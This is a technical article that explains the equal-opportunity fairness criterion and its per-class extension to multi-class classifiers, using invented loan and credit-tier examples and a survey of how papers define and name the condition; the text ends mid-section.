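# Equal opportunity in multi-class classification: treating each class in turn as the positive one, and what this can and cannot guarantee

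## Equal opportunity in yes-or-no decisions

Equal opportunity is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers, the rules or programs that sort people into a fixed set of classes. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) for yes-or-no decisions such as lending, college admission and promotion. It requires that people who deserve the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group, where a group is the people who share a value of a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Researchers still treat it as a standard measure, for instance in *Accept or Deny?* (2025), which tests large language models on loan approval. Many classifiers, however, choose among three or more classes, and the usual way to extend the criterion to them is to treat each class in turn as the favourable one. Most of this extension's strengths,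 and several of its weaknesses, come from the binary criterion.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group a and 500 from group b, and approves everyone with a credit score above 620. Suppose also, unrealistically, that we know who would repay. Each applicant then has a true class (would repay or would default) and a predicted class, since approving a loan amounts to predicting repayment. The counts below are invented.

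| Group | True class | Approved | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Would repay | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| a | Would default | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| b | Would repay | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| b | Would default | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Dividing each row by its total gives each group's conditional confusion matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is the share of the group's members truly in class j whom the classifier places in class k. The rows are (0.80, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.90) for group a, and (0.60, 0.40) and (0.10, 0.90) for group b.

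Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of people truly in a class whom the classifier places there. For the class "would repay", it is 480 out of 600 (80%) in group a and 120 out of 200 (60%) in group b. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the class whom the classifier places in it. Here, that is the share of defaulters who get a loan, which is 10% in both groups. Precision is the share of people placed in the class who truly belong to it. Among people who get loans, 480 out of 520 (92%) repay in group a and 120 out of 150 (80%) in group b. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of a group that truly belongs to the class (60% in group a and 40% in group b), so it is not an entry of the conditional confusion matrix.

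### The criterion

Write 1 for the favourable class and 0 for the other. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity, in the definition of Hardt and colleagues, if

P(predicted 1 | true 1, group a) = P(predicted 1 | true 1, group b),

where the bar means "given". Both sides are recalls, so the criterion is equal recall for class 1. The lender fails it by 20 percentage points: one repayer in five goes without a loan in group a, and two in five in group b.

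The meaning of the equation depends on which outcome is coded as 1. Hardt and colleagues use 1 for the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, being admitted to college or receiving a promotion. Credit analysts often code default as 1 instead, because it is the event they want to detect. Recall is then the share of defaulters whom the lender turns away, which is 90% in both groups. The formula now holds exactly, even though the same 80 repayers in group b still do not get a loan. The equation has its intended meaning only when class 1 is something that people want and, by the standard of the true label, deserve.

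The lender can close the gap by lowering the cut-off for group b to 580. Suppose the lender then approves 40 more repayers and 30 more defaulters.

| Measure | Group a, cut-off 620 | Group b, cut-off 620 | Group b, cut-off 580 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of repayment | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 92% | 80% | 73% |
| Share approved | 52% | 30% | 44% |

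With cut-offs of 620 and 580, equal opportunity holds, but the lender bears 30 additional defaults because the score separates repayers from defaulters less well in group b. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit of the criterion because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the applicants to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better information. This gives the lender a real incentive to improve the score, but the criterion does not guarantee that the lender will do so. A lender could also satisfy it by raising the cut-off for group a until recall there fell to 60%, which would help nobody in group b. Denying every application satisfies it too, with a recall of zero in both groups. The criterion limits the difference in recall between groups but not the level of recall, so it is useful only together with some demand for accuracy.

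### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equal opportunity places no condition on people who would default. Equalized odds, the stricter criterion from the same paper, requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true class. In a yes-or-no decision, this means that the groups have equal recall and equal false positive rates, and therefore identical conditional confusion matrices. The lender with cut-offs of 620 and 580 meets equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because 10% of the defaulters in group a get a loan, compared with 20% in group b.

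To repair this, the lender must either find information that identifies defaulters in group b more reliably or accept worse results in group a by approving 80 of its 400 defaulters instead of 40. With the current score, only the second option is possible. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about real credit scores, noting that an equalized-odds classifier has to be as inaccurate for everyone as it is for the group that is hardest to predict.

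Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, regardless of true class. Here the shares are 52% and 44%, so parity fails as well. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, raise two objections to parity as a definition of fairness. First, it permits careless selection in one group. The lender could keep its cut-off for group a, choose 260 members of group b by lottery, and meet parity at 52%, but only about 104 of the 200 repayers in group b would then get a loan. Second, it rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In this example, approving exactly the people who will repay means approving 60% of group a and 40% of group b.

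The conflict between parity and equalized odds follows from a short identity. In any group,

share approved = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

difference in shares approved = (recall − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates).

With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the difference in approval rates is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if recall equals the false positive rate, which would mean that repayers are no more likely to get a loan than defaulters. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows graphically that the two criteria hold together only with balanced base rates or a random classifier. Equal opportunity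 is easier to combine with parity because it allows false positive rates to differ. Our lender could achieve both by approving 100 of the 300 defaulters in group b, though probably no one would want that.

How much the choice of criterion matters depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided the people into four racial groups, and counted as defaulters those who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They then calculated the most profitable cut-offs under each criterion for a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but it made qualifying much harder for black applicants who would not have defaulted than for white or Asian applicants who would not have defaulted. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and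 demographic parity 69.8%, so equal opportunity gave up less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity. These figures apply to one score and one assumed lender, and the researchers chose default on any account, rather than on the new loan, partly because it makes the criteria easier to tell apart.

### Dependence on the recorded labels

To check equal opportunity, an auditor needs to know each person's group, true class and predicted class. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion oblivious because it ignores how the classifier arrived at its predictions, and they show a limit of such criteria with two constructed cases. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which predicts repayment and happens to differ between groups. True outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same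 joint distribution in both cases, so no test based only on these three facts can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer their criteria as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness.

Of the three facts, the true class is the hardest to obtain. Its importance is clearest with a perfect classifier, whose predicted class always equals the true class. P(predicted 1 | true 1) is then 1 in every group, so equal opportunity holds whatever the base rates are. The false positive rate is 0 in every group, so equalized odds holds too. Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage over demographic parity, because fairness and accuracy are then aligned. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls criteria that a perfect classifier always satisfies "conservative", and points out that they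 can perpetuate any bias already in the recorded labels.

In the loan example, suppose the lender's records wrongly list 50 of the 200 repayers in group b as defaulters and are otherwise correct. A classifier that reproduces the records exactly approves the other 150. Recall computed from these records is 100% in both groups, so an audit that relies on them would show no gap. But the classifier approved only 150 of the 200 people in group b who actually repaid, so its true recall there is 75%, which is 25 percentage points lower than in group a.

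Errors of this kind are called label bias. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give the examples of arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol, and medical records, which miss illness in people with poor access to care. In experiments on seven datasets, they switched some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training, and in separate runs removed some of that group's examples. They concluded that the literature overstates the harm from missing examples and that label bias is the more serious problem. They could see the damage because they had left the test labels unaltered, but an auditor who has only the distorted records has no unaltered labels to compare against.

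Lending is also difficult because most of the labels do not exist. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles the 2012 records of the online lender LendingClub: 390,644 applications, of which 53,367 became loans and 337,277 were rejected. Of the loans, 8,644 defaulted, so LendingClub approved 44,723 people who repaid. Its recall is that number divided by the number of all applicants who would have repaid, including those it rejected. Recall was therefore 100% if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and under 12% if all of them would have. The records alone are compatible with anything in between, and the same uncertainty applies to each group separately.

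Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that comparing groups on the approved loans alone always gives an equal-opportunity gap of exactly zero, whatever the true gap. This is because, among approved applicants, 100% of repayers were approved in every group.

The alternative is to estimate the missing labels with a second model, whose errors then enter the measurement. At the cut-off of 580, the lender rejects 280 members of group b, of whom 40 would have repaid. If the second model puts that number at 20, estimated recall is 160 out of 180, or 89%, when true recall is 80%. In the general form given by Valdrighi and colleagues, estimated recall equals true recall multiplied by 1 − rε/q, where r is the group's rejection rate, ε is the model's average error on rejected applicants (positive if it predicts too many repayers), and q is the share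 of the whole group counted as repayers once the estimates are included. The distortion grows with the rejection rate, so a lender that rejects more of one group will tend to measure that group's recall less reliably. The equal opportunity formula cannot correct for a poorly chosen outcome, and Hardt and colleagues had warned in general terms that the true outcome may be unavailable, unreliable or biased, and that choosing it takes knowledge of the field.

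### A decision with three outcomes

All of this assumes two classes, one of which is the good one, but lenders often choose among more. Grazioso and colleagues describe a credit model that sorts applicants into three tiers: prime, subprime and reject. Prime is the best tier to receive, but an auditor who makes it class 1 and compares recall across groups learns nothing about applicants whose true tier is subprime. The model may wrongly promote these applicants to prime or wrongly reject them, and wrongful rejection may be far more frequent in one group. Making subprime class 1 instead would leave out the prime applicants and count an undeserved promotion to prime as a lost opportunity. No single tier can therefore serve as the positive class in the way repayment did in the yes-or-no decision.

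The standard way around this is one-versus-rest, which turns a decision among K classes into K yes-or-no problems, here prime or not, subprime or not, and reject or not. In each problem, one class is class 1 and all the others merge into class 0. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) generalise equal opportunity similarly in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, by treating each class in turn as positive and requiring equal recall across groups for each.

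## Equal recall for every class

Per-class equal opportunity extends the original criterion from one favourable class to all K classes: within each class, every group must have the same recall. In symbols, for every class k and every pair of groups a and b,

P(predicted k | true k, group a) = P(predicted k | true k, group b).

These recalls are the diagonal entries of the conditional confusion matrices, so a classifier satisfies the criterion exactly when the matrices of all groups have the same diagonal. The criterion compares recall between groups within each class, not between classes, so a classifier can find 95% of the members of one class and 30% of the members of another and still satisfy it, provided that each figure is the same in every group. If a group has no members in some class, its recall there is undefined, and the criterion cannot be checked for that class.

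Suppose the three-tier credit model produces the following invented counts.

| Group | True tier | Placed in prime | Placed in subprime | Rejected | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Prime | 160 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 80% |
| a | Subprime | 30 | 210 | 60 | 300 | 70% |
| a | Reject | 10 | 90 | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| b | Prime | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 80% |
| b | Subprime | 10 | 110 | 80 | 200 | 55% |
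| b | Reject | 5 | 45 | 200 | 250 | 80% |

An auditor who treats prime as the only positive class finds a recall of 80% in both groups and concludes that equal opportunity holds. But per-class equal opportunity fails, because recall for subprime differs by 15 percentage points between the groups. This gap matters to applicants because the model rejects 20% of the true subprime applicants in group a and 40% of those in group b.

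### Recall in a one-versus-rest table

An auditor can compute these recalls from the full table or from K one-versus-rest tables, and the results are identical. Write n_jk for the number of people in a group who are truly in class j and whom the classifier places in class k. Recall for class k is then

n_kk / (n_k1 + n_k2 + … + n_kK).

One-versus-rest merges all the columns except column k, and all the rows except row k. Merging columns adds up the mistakes in row k, which changes neither n_kk nor the row total. Merging the other rows does not affect row k at all. For subprime in group b, the merged table is:

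| True tier in group b | Placed in subprime | Placed elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Not subprime | 53 | 247 | 300 |

Recall is 110 out of 200, or 55%, as before. The merged table no longer separates the 90 misses into 10 promotions to prime and 80 rejections, but recall doesn't depend on that split. The identity applies when the auditor merges the predictions of a single K-class classifier. If an engineer instead trains K separate yes-or-no classifiers, their predictions, and therefore their recalls, may differ from those of the K-class classifier.

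The share of a class that the classifier misses is 1 minus recall, so equal recall and equal miss rates are the same requirement. For this reason, Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2023) drop the criterion "overall misclassification rate" from their list in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*.

### Approximate equality

Exact equality is rare in real data, so researchers usually allow a tolerance, but they differ in which groups they compare. Rouzot and colleagues compare one protected group with everyone else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, compare each group's recall with that of the whole population and require the difference to be at most ξ.

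With two groups, the two versions agree when the tolerance is zero but differ when it is positive, because the population's recall is an average of the groups' recalls, weighted by how many members of the class each group has. If the larger group supplies a share w of the class, the smaller group's recall differs from this average by w times the recall gap, so the condition allows a gap of up to ξ/w. If ξ is 5 percentage points, the gap can be 10 points in a class split evenly between the groups, but only about 5.6 points in a class where one group supplies 90% of the members.

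Rouzot and colleagues define the criterion as equal recall, but the constraint printed for their optimisation program divides the number of correct predictions for class k by the size of the whole group instead of by the number of group members truly in class k. This gives recall multiplied by the group's base rate for class k. If the base rates are 60% and 40%, a perfect classifier would score 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, so it would appear to have a gap of 20 points. This may be only a misprint, but anyone who implements the constraint as printed would enforce a different criterion.

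### Counting the constraints

The original criterion requires recall on one class to be equal across G groups. This takes G − 1 constraints, each comparing the first group with one of the others. Per-class equal opportunity requires the same for each of K classes, so it has K(G − 1) constraints.

Full equalized odds requires the whole conditional confusion matrix to be the same in every group. The matrix has K² entries, but each row sums to 1, so the last entry in a row follows from the others and only K − 1 entries per row are free. With K rows, that makes K(K − 1)(G − 1) constraints. For two groups:

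| Number of classes | Original criterion | Per-class equal opportunity | Full equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (one class chosen as positive) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 (one class chosen as positive) | 3 | 6 |
| 28 | 1 (one class chosen as positive) | 28 | 756 |

With four groups, every entry triples, so 28 classes give 84 constraints for the per-class criterion and 2,268 for full equalized odds. Rouzot and colleagues count K² constraints for full equalized odds with two groups, which would be 784 for 28 classes, because they include one equation for every cell, even the 28 that follow from the rest.

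The row for two classes shows an awkward property of the extension. A yes-or-no classifier has only two recalls, one for class 1 and one for class 0, and these fix its entire matrix:

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | recall for class 1 | 1 − recall for class 1 |
| 0 | 1 − recall for class 0 | recall for class 0 |

If both recalls are equal across groups, the matrices are identical and equalized odds holds. With K = 2, per-class equal opportunity is therefore the same criterion as equalized odds, and stricter than the original equal opportunity criterion. The lender with cut-offs of 620 and 580 satisfied the original criterion because recall among repayers was 80% in both groups. It fails the per-class version because it turns away 90% of defaulters in group a but only 80% in group b. Software that applies the multi-class formula to a yes-or-no decision can therefore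 report a violation even when the decision satisfies Hardt and colleagues' definition.

With three or more classes, the per-class criterion no longer implies equalized odds. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) explains that with two classes, recall determines how the classifier distributes the members of a true class over its predictions, but with more classes, two groups can have the same recall and very different errors. For K classes and G groups, the per-class criterion leaves K(K − 2)(G − 1) of the equalized-odds equations unenforced. With two groups, this is 0 equations for two classes, 3 for three and 728 for 28, so the criterion is nearly as strong as equalized odds when there are few classes but much weaker when there are many.

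### Perfect and constant classifiers

A perfect classifier has 100% recall for every class in every group, so it passes for any number of classes. As in the binary case, this result depends on correct labels.

A classifier that places everyone in the same class also gives both groups equal recall for each class. If the credit model rejects every applicant, recall in both groups is 100% for reject and 0% for prime and subprime. A lottery that ignores the applicant and assigns each tier with a fixed probability does too, because recall for a tier then equals that probability in every group. Both classifiers also satisfy full equalized odds and demographic parity, so adding either criterion would not exclude them.

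To prove that a best classifier exists, Zhang and colleagues first need at least one classifier that meets their constraints exactly, and they use the one that assigns everyone to the same class. Rouzot and colleagues use a classifier that always predicts the most common class as their baseline for perfect fairness.

Rouzot and colleagues use a dataset of 6,497 wines graded good, medium or bad, with red and white standing in for the protected groups. About 77% of the wines are medium, so a classifier that calls every wine medium is about 77% accurate and has no recall gap between red and white. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the three recalls, is only 33%, because it finds every medium wine and none of the others. They measure performance on the wine data with balanced accuracy because the classes are so uneven. Any constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of 1/K, where K is the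 number of classes, so reporting the recalls alongside the gaps makes such a classifier easy to spot.

### From a measurement to a criterion

Researchers measured recall gaps class by class before they wrote down the criterion. In the best-known example, *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied how well classifiers recognise the occupations of women and men. They were interested in automated recruiting, where a system may need to work out someone's occupation from a web page before it can suggest them for a job.

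They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse". This produced 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. They inferred a binary gender from the pronouns, and acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither category. The classifier predicted each person's occupation from their biography, with the opening sentence that stated it removed. They trained on 65% of the biographies, validated on 10% and tested on 25%.

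De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of representing the text: a record of which words occur, an average of word embeddings (numerical vectors that capture how words are used), and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in sequence. They trained each version twice, once on the ordinary text and once after deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". For every occupation, they subtracted men's recall from women's, so the sign of the gap shows which gender the classifier recognises less often.

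The classifier tended to have lower recall for whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three representations. Deleting the explicit gender words made the gaps smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74.

Surgeons illustrate the consequence. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-occurrence classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this always happens when the under-represented gender has the lower recall. A group's share of the correctly identified people is

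(its share of the class) × (its recall) / (recall in the class as a whole),

and this is smaller than its original share whenever its recall is below the overall figure. A recruiter who relied on such a classifier would start from a pool of surgeons even more male than the profession represented in the data.

A second test supports the view that the classifiers used gender, which a correlation over 28 occupations cannot show by itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped the remaining gender words for their counterparts and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-occurrence classifier, 12.2% with the embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. The gaps that remain after deletion are harder to explain, because women and men in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or have different specialities, and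 the data cannot separate the two. The subjects of online biographies also differ from the workforce as a whole, although the researchers doubt that this undermines their findings.

De-Arteaga and colleagues called their measure "closely related" to equal opportunity but did not propose a new criterion. Two papers from 2022 did. Shen and colleagues, who cite *Bias in Bios* as a precedent for their fairness measure, wrote that they "slightly modify the definition" of equal opportunity to cover every class, and they built a training method on it. Their formula covers two groups. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, defined "multiclass equality of opportunity" for any number of groups, requiring the conditional confusion matrices to have equal diagonals. They proposed it as one of several targets for an algorithm that adjusts a finished classifier's predictions.

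### Names in use

Most later papers shortened the name to "equal opportunity", which other researchers were already using for different conditions. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, study classifiers with K classes but define equal opportunity for class 1 alone. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, also consider only people truly in class 1, but require the predictions for them to be statistically independent of group. With more than two classes, the groups must then have the same recall for class 1 and the same pattern of mistakes among its members. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, use the per-class condition under a longer name.

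| Condition | Constraints for two groups | Where it appears, and under what name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall for class 1 | 1 | Yang and colleagues: equal opportunity |
| Equal distribution of all predictions for people truly in class 1 | K − 1 | Monnier and colleagues: equal opportunity |
| Equal recall for every class | K | Putzel and Lee: multiclass equality of opportunity; Shen and colleagues, Rouzot and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues: equal opportunity; Purificato and colleagues: multiclass and multigroup equal opportunity |

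With two classes, the conditions used by Yang and by Monnier both reduce to the original criterion, whereas the per-class condition becomes equalized odds. With three or more, the *MIFair* condition can hold when the per-class condition fails, and vice versa. In the credit example, with prime as class 1, suppose the model classifies 80% of true prime applicants as prime in both groups, but rejects most of the rest in one group and downgrades most of them to subprime in the other. The per-class condition may then hold while the *MIFair* condition fails. If the model instead treats true prime applicants the same in both groups but correctly identifies a smaller share of true subprime applicants in group b, only the per-class condition fails. A reported equal opportunity score for a multi-class model is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

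Readers cannot always tell from a paper's citations which condition it uses. Rouzot and colleagues attribute the per-class version partly to Yang and colleagues, whose formula covers only class 1. Rouzot and colleagues also call the per-class version "overall accuracy", citing *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (2022), where the accuracy condition requires each group to have the same total share of correct predictions. That share is each class's base rate times its recall, summed over all classes, so it depends on the mix of classes in each group. In the original loan example, the lender's recalls in group a are 80% for repayers and 90% for defaulters. Since 60% of the group are repayers, its accuracy is 84%. A group with the same recalls but only 40% repayers would have an accuracy of 86%. Groups can therefore have equal recall in every class and still differ in accuracy. They can also have equal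 accuracy when their recalls differ.

Purificato and colleagues use a similar phrase, "overall accuracy equality", for another condition, in which the recalls of all the classes must add up to the same total in each group. With two classes, recalls of 80% and 60% in one group and 60% and 80% in the other would satisfy it, even though the groups differ by 20 points in each class.

They also remark that their multi-class equal opportunity would extend equalized odds to more than two classes. The two criteria do match for two classes, but with three, multi-class equal opportunity enforces only half of the equations that equalized odds requires. Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalized odds already covers any number of classes, so it needs no extension.

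### The case against calling it equal opportunity

Grazioso and colleagues object to calling equal recall in every class "equal opportunity". In their classification of fairness metrics, they mark equal opportunity as "not generalizable" beyond two classes and call the multi-class condition "Diagonal Equality". They argue that binary equal opportunity constrains one row of the confusion matrix, which covers the people in one true class. Predictive equality constrains the other row by requiring equal false positive rates. Diagonal Equality constrains one entry from every row. In their view, this is a different way of dividing up the matrix, and the binary criterion is not a special case of Diagonal Equality.

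They have mathematical grounds for this point, since the per-class condition becomes equalized odds when K is 2. Hardt and colleagues also define equal opportunity only for a "binary predictor" in the original paper. The claim that no generalisation exists is harder to defend. The *MIFair* condition and equal recall for one chosen class both use a single row, work for any number of classes and reduce to the original criterion when there are two. Both are therefore generalisations in the ordinary sense, although researchers who want to cover everyone prefer the diagonal because neither condition compares recall for members of the other classes.

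The name "Diagonal Equality" does have the advantage of not suggesting that every class is an opportunity. Its companion, "Off-diagonal Equality", requires each type of mistake to be equally common in every group, and is less useful as a separate criterion. Recall for a class is 1 minus the sum of the mistake rates in its row of the confusion matrix, so equal mistake rates imply equal recall. Grazioso and colleagues prove that exact off-diagonal equality is the same as full equalized odds. They keep the criterion because exact equality hardly ever occurs, and the size of the off-diagonal differences can still be informative.

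Zhang and colleagues, also writing in 2026, still use the older name, "Equal Opportunity", for the same condition. Grazioso and colleagues credit the condition to Rouzot and colleagues and to Purificato and colleagues, and describe Purificato's version as the complete one because it allows more than two groups. However, Putzel and Lee had published that form two years before Purificato.

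## Which classes count as an opportunity

In a yes-or-no decision, the positive class is usually the outcome that people want. *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, 2020) describes it as the class "preferred by all individuals", such as receiving a loan or bail. One-versus-rest drops this condition. When an auditor checks recall for the reject tier of a credit model, "reject" is the positive class, and a true positive is someone the model rightly rejects. The per-class criterion therefore equalises the rate of correct recognition, whether the class is a benefit, a burden or neither.

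Papers that use the word "benefit" do not always establish which classes count as opportunities. Monnier and colleagues call the prediction for people truly in class 1 a "benefit", but they acknowledge that it may be a detriment instead, and their measure has the same value either way.

### The argument for including every class

The case for extending equal opportunity to every class assumes that no class is privileged, so there is no reason to check only one, and that correct recognition matters to the people in each class. If both assumptions are true, a person's group should not affect their chance of being correctly recognised, so recall should be equal across groups within each class. Whether they are true depends on what an organisation does with the labels.

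| Decision | Is one class better to receive than the others? | Does correct recognition benefit the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation labels | Usually not | Yes, in every class |
| Medical triage | Emergency brings the fastest care | Yes for emergencies, doubtful for routine cases |
| Credit tiers | Prime is best | Yes for prime, disputed for reject |
| Recidivism risk bands | Low is best | Yes for low, no for high |

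The argument works best for occupations. The kind of recruiting system De-Arteaga and colleagues had in mind suggests surgeons for surgical jobs and nurses for nursing jobs. Neither label is an advantage in itself, because a nurse misclassified as a surgeon misses suitable offers, just as a surgeon misclassified as a nurse does. Equal recall between groups in each of the 28 occupations is then close to equal opportunity in the ordinary sense.

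Grazioso and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a hospital that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency. If the model recognises 90% of emergencies in one group and 60% in another, critically ill patients in the second group are more likely to miss immediate care, and the case for equal recall is as strong as it is for loans. But the criterion also applies to routine patients, and if the model wrongly marks one as urgent, that patient may just see a doctor sooner. Lower recall is therefore not obviously a disadvantage to routine patients, although the hospital and the other patients in the queue have good reason to want accurate labels.

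In credit, nearly everyone would rather be prime than subprime, and subprime than rejected, so the classes are not equally desirable. An applicant correctly classified as "reject" gets no loan, but this is not clearly a loss. *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2023) points out that a loan approval helps applicants who will repay and harms those who will default. On that view, a correct rejection protects the applicant, though someone who needs the money now may disagree.

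Risk bands in criminal justice are the clearest case where being correctly classified harms the person, since a high-risk label can mean a refusal of bail or a longer detention. Suppose courts hold everyone with this label in custody, and a model correctly labels 80 of 100 high-risk defendants in group a and 60 of 100 in group b. The per-class criterion counts this as a shortfall for group b, even though high-risk defendants in group b go home more often. The court could close the gap by holding 20 more of them. This may be justified because people who pose the same risk should face the same consequences, but it would equalize a burden without giving anyone in group b an opportunity. For this kind of decision, Grazioso and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model wrongly flags people in each group who would not reoffend.

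Custody can also change a person's true class. Blandin and Kash discuss "backlash" individuals, who reoffend only if a court sends them to prison. Suppose group b also contains 100 such people, and the model labels all of them high-risk. They go to prison, reoffend later, and enter the records as truly high-risk. Recall in group b is now 160 out of 200, or 80%, the same as in group a, because the court imprisoned 100 people who would otherwise have committed no further crime.

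Putzel and Lee motivate the criterion with a college deciding which admitted students join an honours programme, which receive a scholarship and which get regular admission. They argue that because all three outcomes are positive, differences between groups in false detections may not be critical as long as recall is fair. But positive outcomes are not always equally good. A student who deserves a scholarship and gets regular admission loses money, while one who gets an honours place instead may or may not mind. For a model that predicts how soon someone will reoffend, Putzel and Lee ask for equality of the whole confusion matrix, because some mistakes are much worse than others. They choose between the two criteria by judging what the outcomes mean for people, which neither formula takes into account.

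### Equal recall with unequal benefit

One way to include the information is to assign each outcome a value. In an invented example, a credit model sorts 300 applicants from each group, with 100 truly in each tier. A prime loan is worth 10 points to an applicant, a subprime loan 6 and a rejection 0, whatever the applicant's true tier.

| True tier | Group a: prime / subprime / rejected | Group b: prime / subprime / rejected | Recall in both groups | Average benefit in a | Average benefit in b |
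|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 80 / 15 / 5 | 80 / 5 / 15 | 80% | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Subprime | 20 / 70 / 10 | 5 / 70 / 25 | 70% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Reject | 5 / 15 / 80 | 5 / 15 / 80 | 80% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All applicants | 105 / 100 / 95 | 90 / 90 / 120 | | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Per-class equal opportunity holds exactly, yet applicants in group b get less on average. Base rates are the same in both groups, so they cannot be the reason.

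In general, let u(j, k) be the benefit to a person truly in class j whom the classifier places in class k, and let M_g(j, k) be the corresponding entry of group g's conditional confusion matrix. The average benefit to members of group g who are truly in class j is

B_g(j) = u(j, 1) M_g(j, 1) + … + u(j, K) M_g(j, K).

For true subprime applicants in group b, this is 10 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.25 = 4.7. A criterion based on benefit would require B_a(j) = B_b(j) for every true class j, which is as many constraints as the per-class criterion has.

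If a correct prediction is worth 1 and every mistake 0, B_g(j) is simply recall. More generally, if all mistakes affecting class j are worth the same amount c, then

B_g(j) = c + (u(j, j) − c) × recall,

and equal recall guarantees equal benefit. If two of the mistakes differ in value, moving people from one to the other changes the average benefit but leaves recall as it was. In the subprime row, 15 more people in group b than in group a get a rejection instead of a prime loan, which costs them 10 points each. With two classes, this cannot happen.

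### Naming the favourable classes

An auditor who does not want to assign numbers can name a set F of favourable classes and check only those. Requiring equal recall for each class in F gives the original criterion if F has one member and the per-class criterion if F contains every class. For credit, F would contain prime and subprime. This removes the odd requirement that the model refuse people equally well, but it would not reveal the problem in the example, where recall is equal anyway. A version that merges the favourable classes would:

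P(predicted in F | true in F, group a) = P(predicted in F | true in F, group b).

The model offers some kind of loan to 185 of the 200 people who qualify for one in group a (92.5%) and to 160 of 200 in group b (80%). The drawback is that a prime applicant who gets a subprime loan counts as a success.

Blandin and Kash define a good outcome by its benefit to the person instead of by its class. They write W for a person's benefit and τ for the lowest benefit that counts as good, and compare P(W ≥ τ) between groups. They note that a ranking of outcomes would work as well as numbers, since the auditor only needs to know which outcomes are good. If a good outcome means at least the tier that an applicant qualifies for, 90% of true subprime applicants in group a get one, compared with 75% in group b.

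They also replace the true class with a broader idea of who qualifies. A person is qualified if some available decision would benefit both that person and the decision maker. Writing Γ = 1 for such people, their version of equal opportunity is

P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, group a) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, group b).

A skilled job candidate qualifies because hiring them is good for both sides. An applicant who would default on any loan does not qualify, so rejecting them denies no opportunity. The 100 people who would reoffend only after prison qualify for release because both they and the court would be better off, and a model that sends them all to prison can no longer pass by changing their records. This is hard to audit because the auditor has to know what would have happened after a decision that nobody made, a problem lenders also face with rejected applicants.

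Blandin and Kash had presented the framework earlier in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), which observes that researchers carried fairness definitions into new settings "by implementing their closest mathematical equivalent". They were writing about areas such as reinforcement learning, but the description also fits per-class equal opportunity, which keeps the recall formula and drops the condition that the class be worth having.

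### Equal expected benefit and envy

Hossain and colleagues borrow two ideas from the economics of dividing goods fairly. Group equitability requires the average benefit that people get from their own outcomes to be the same in both groups:

average of u(x, outcome of x) over group a = average of u(y, outcome of y) over group b.

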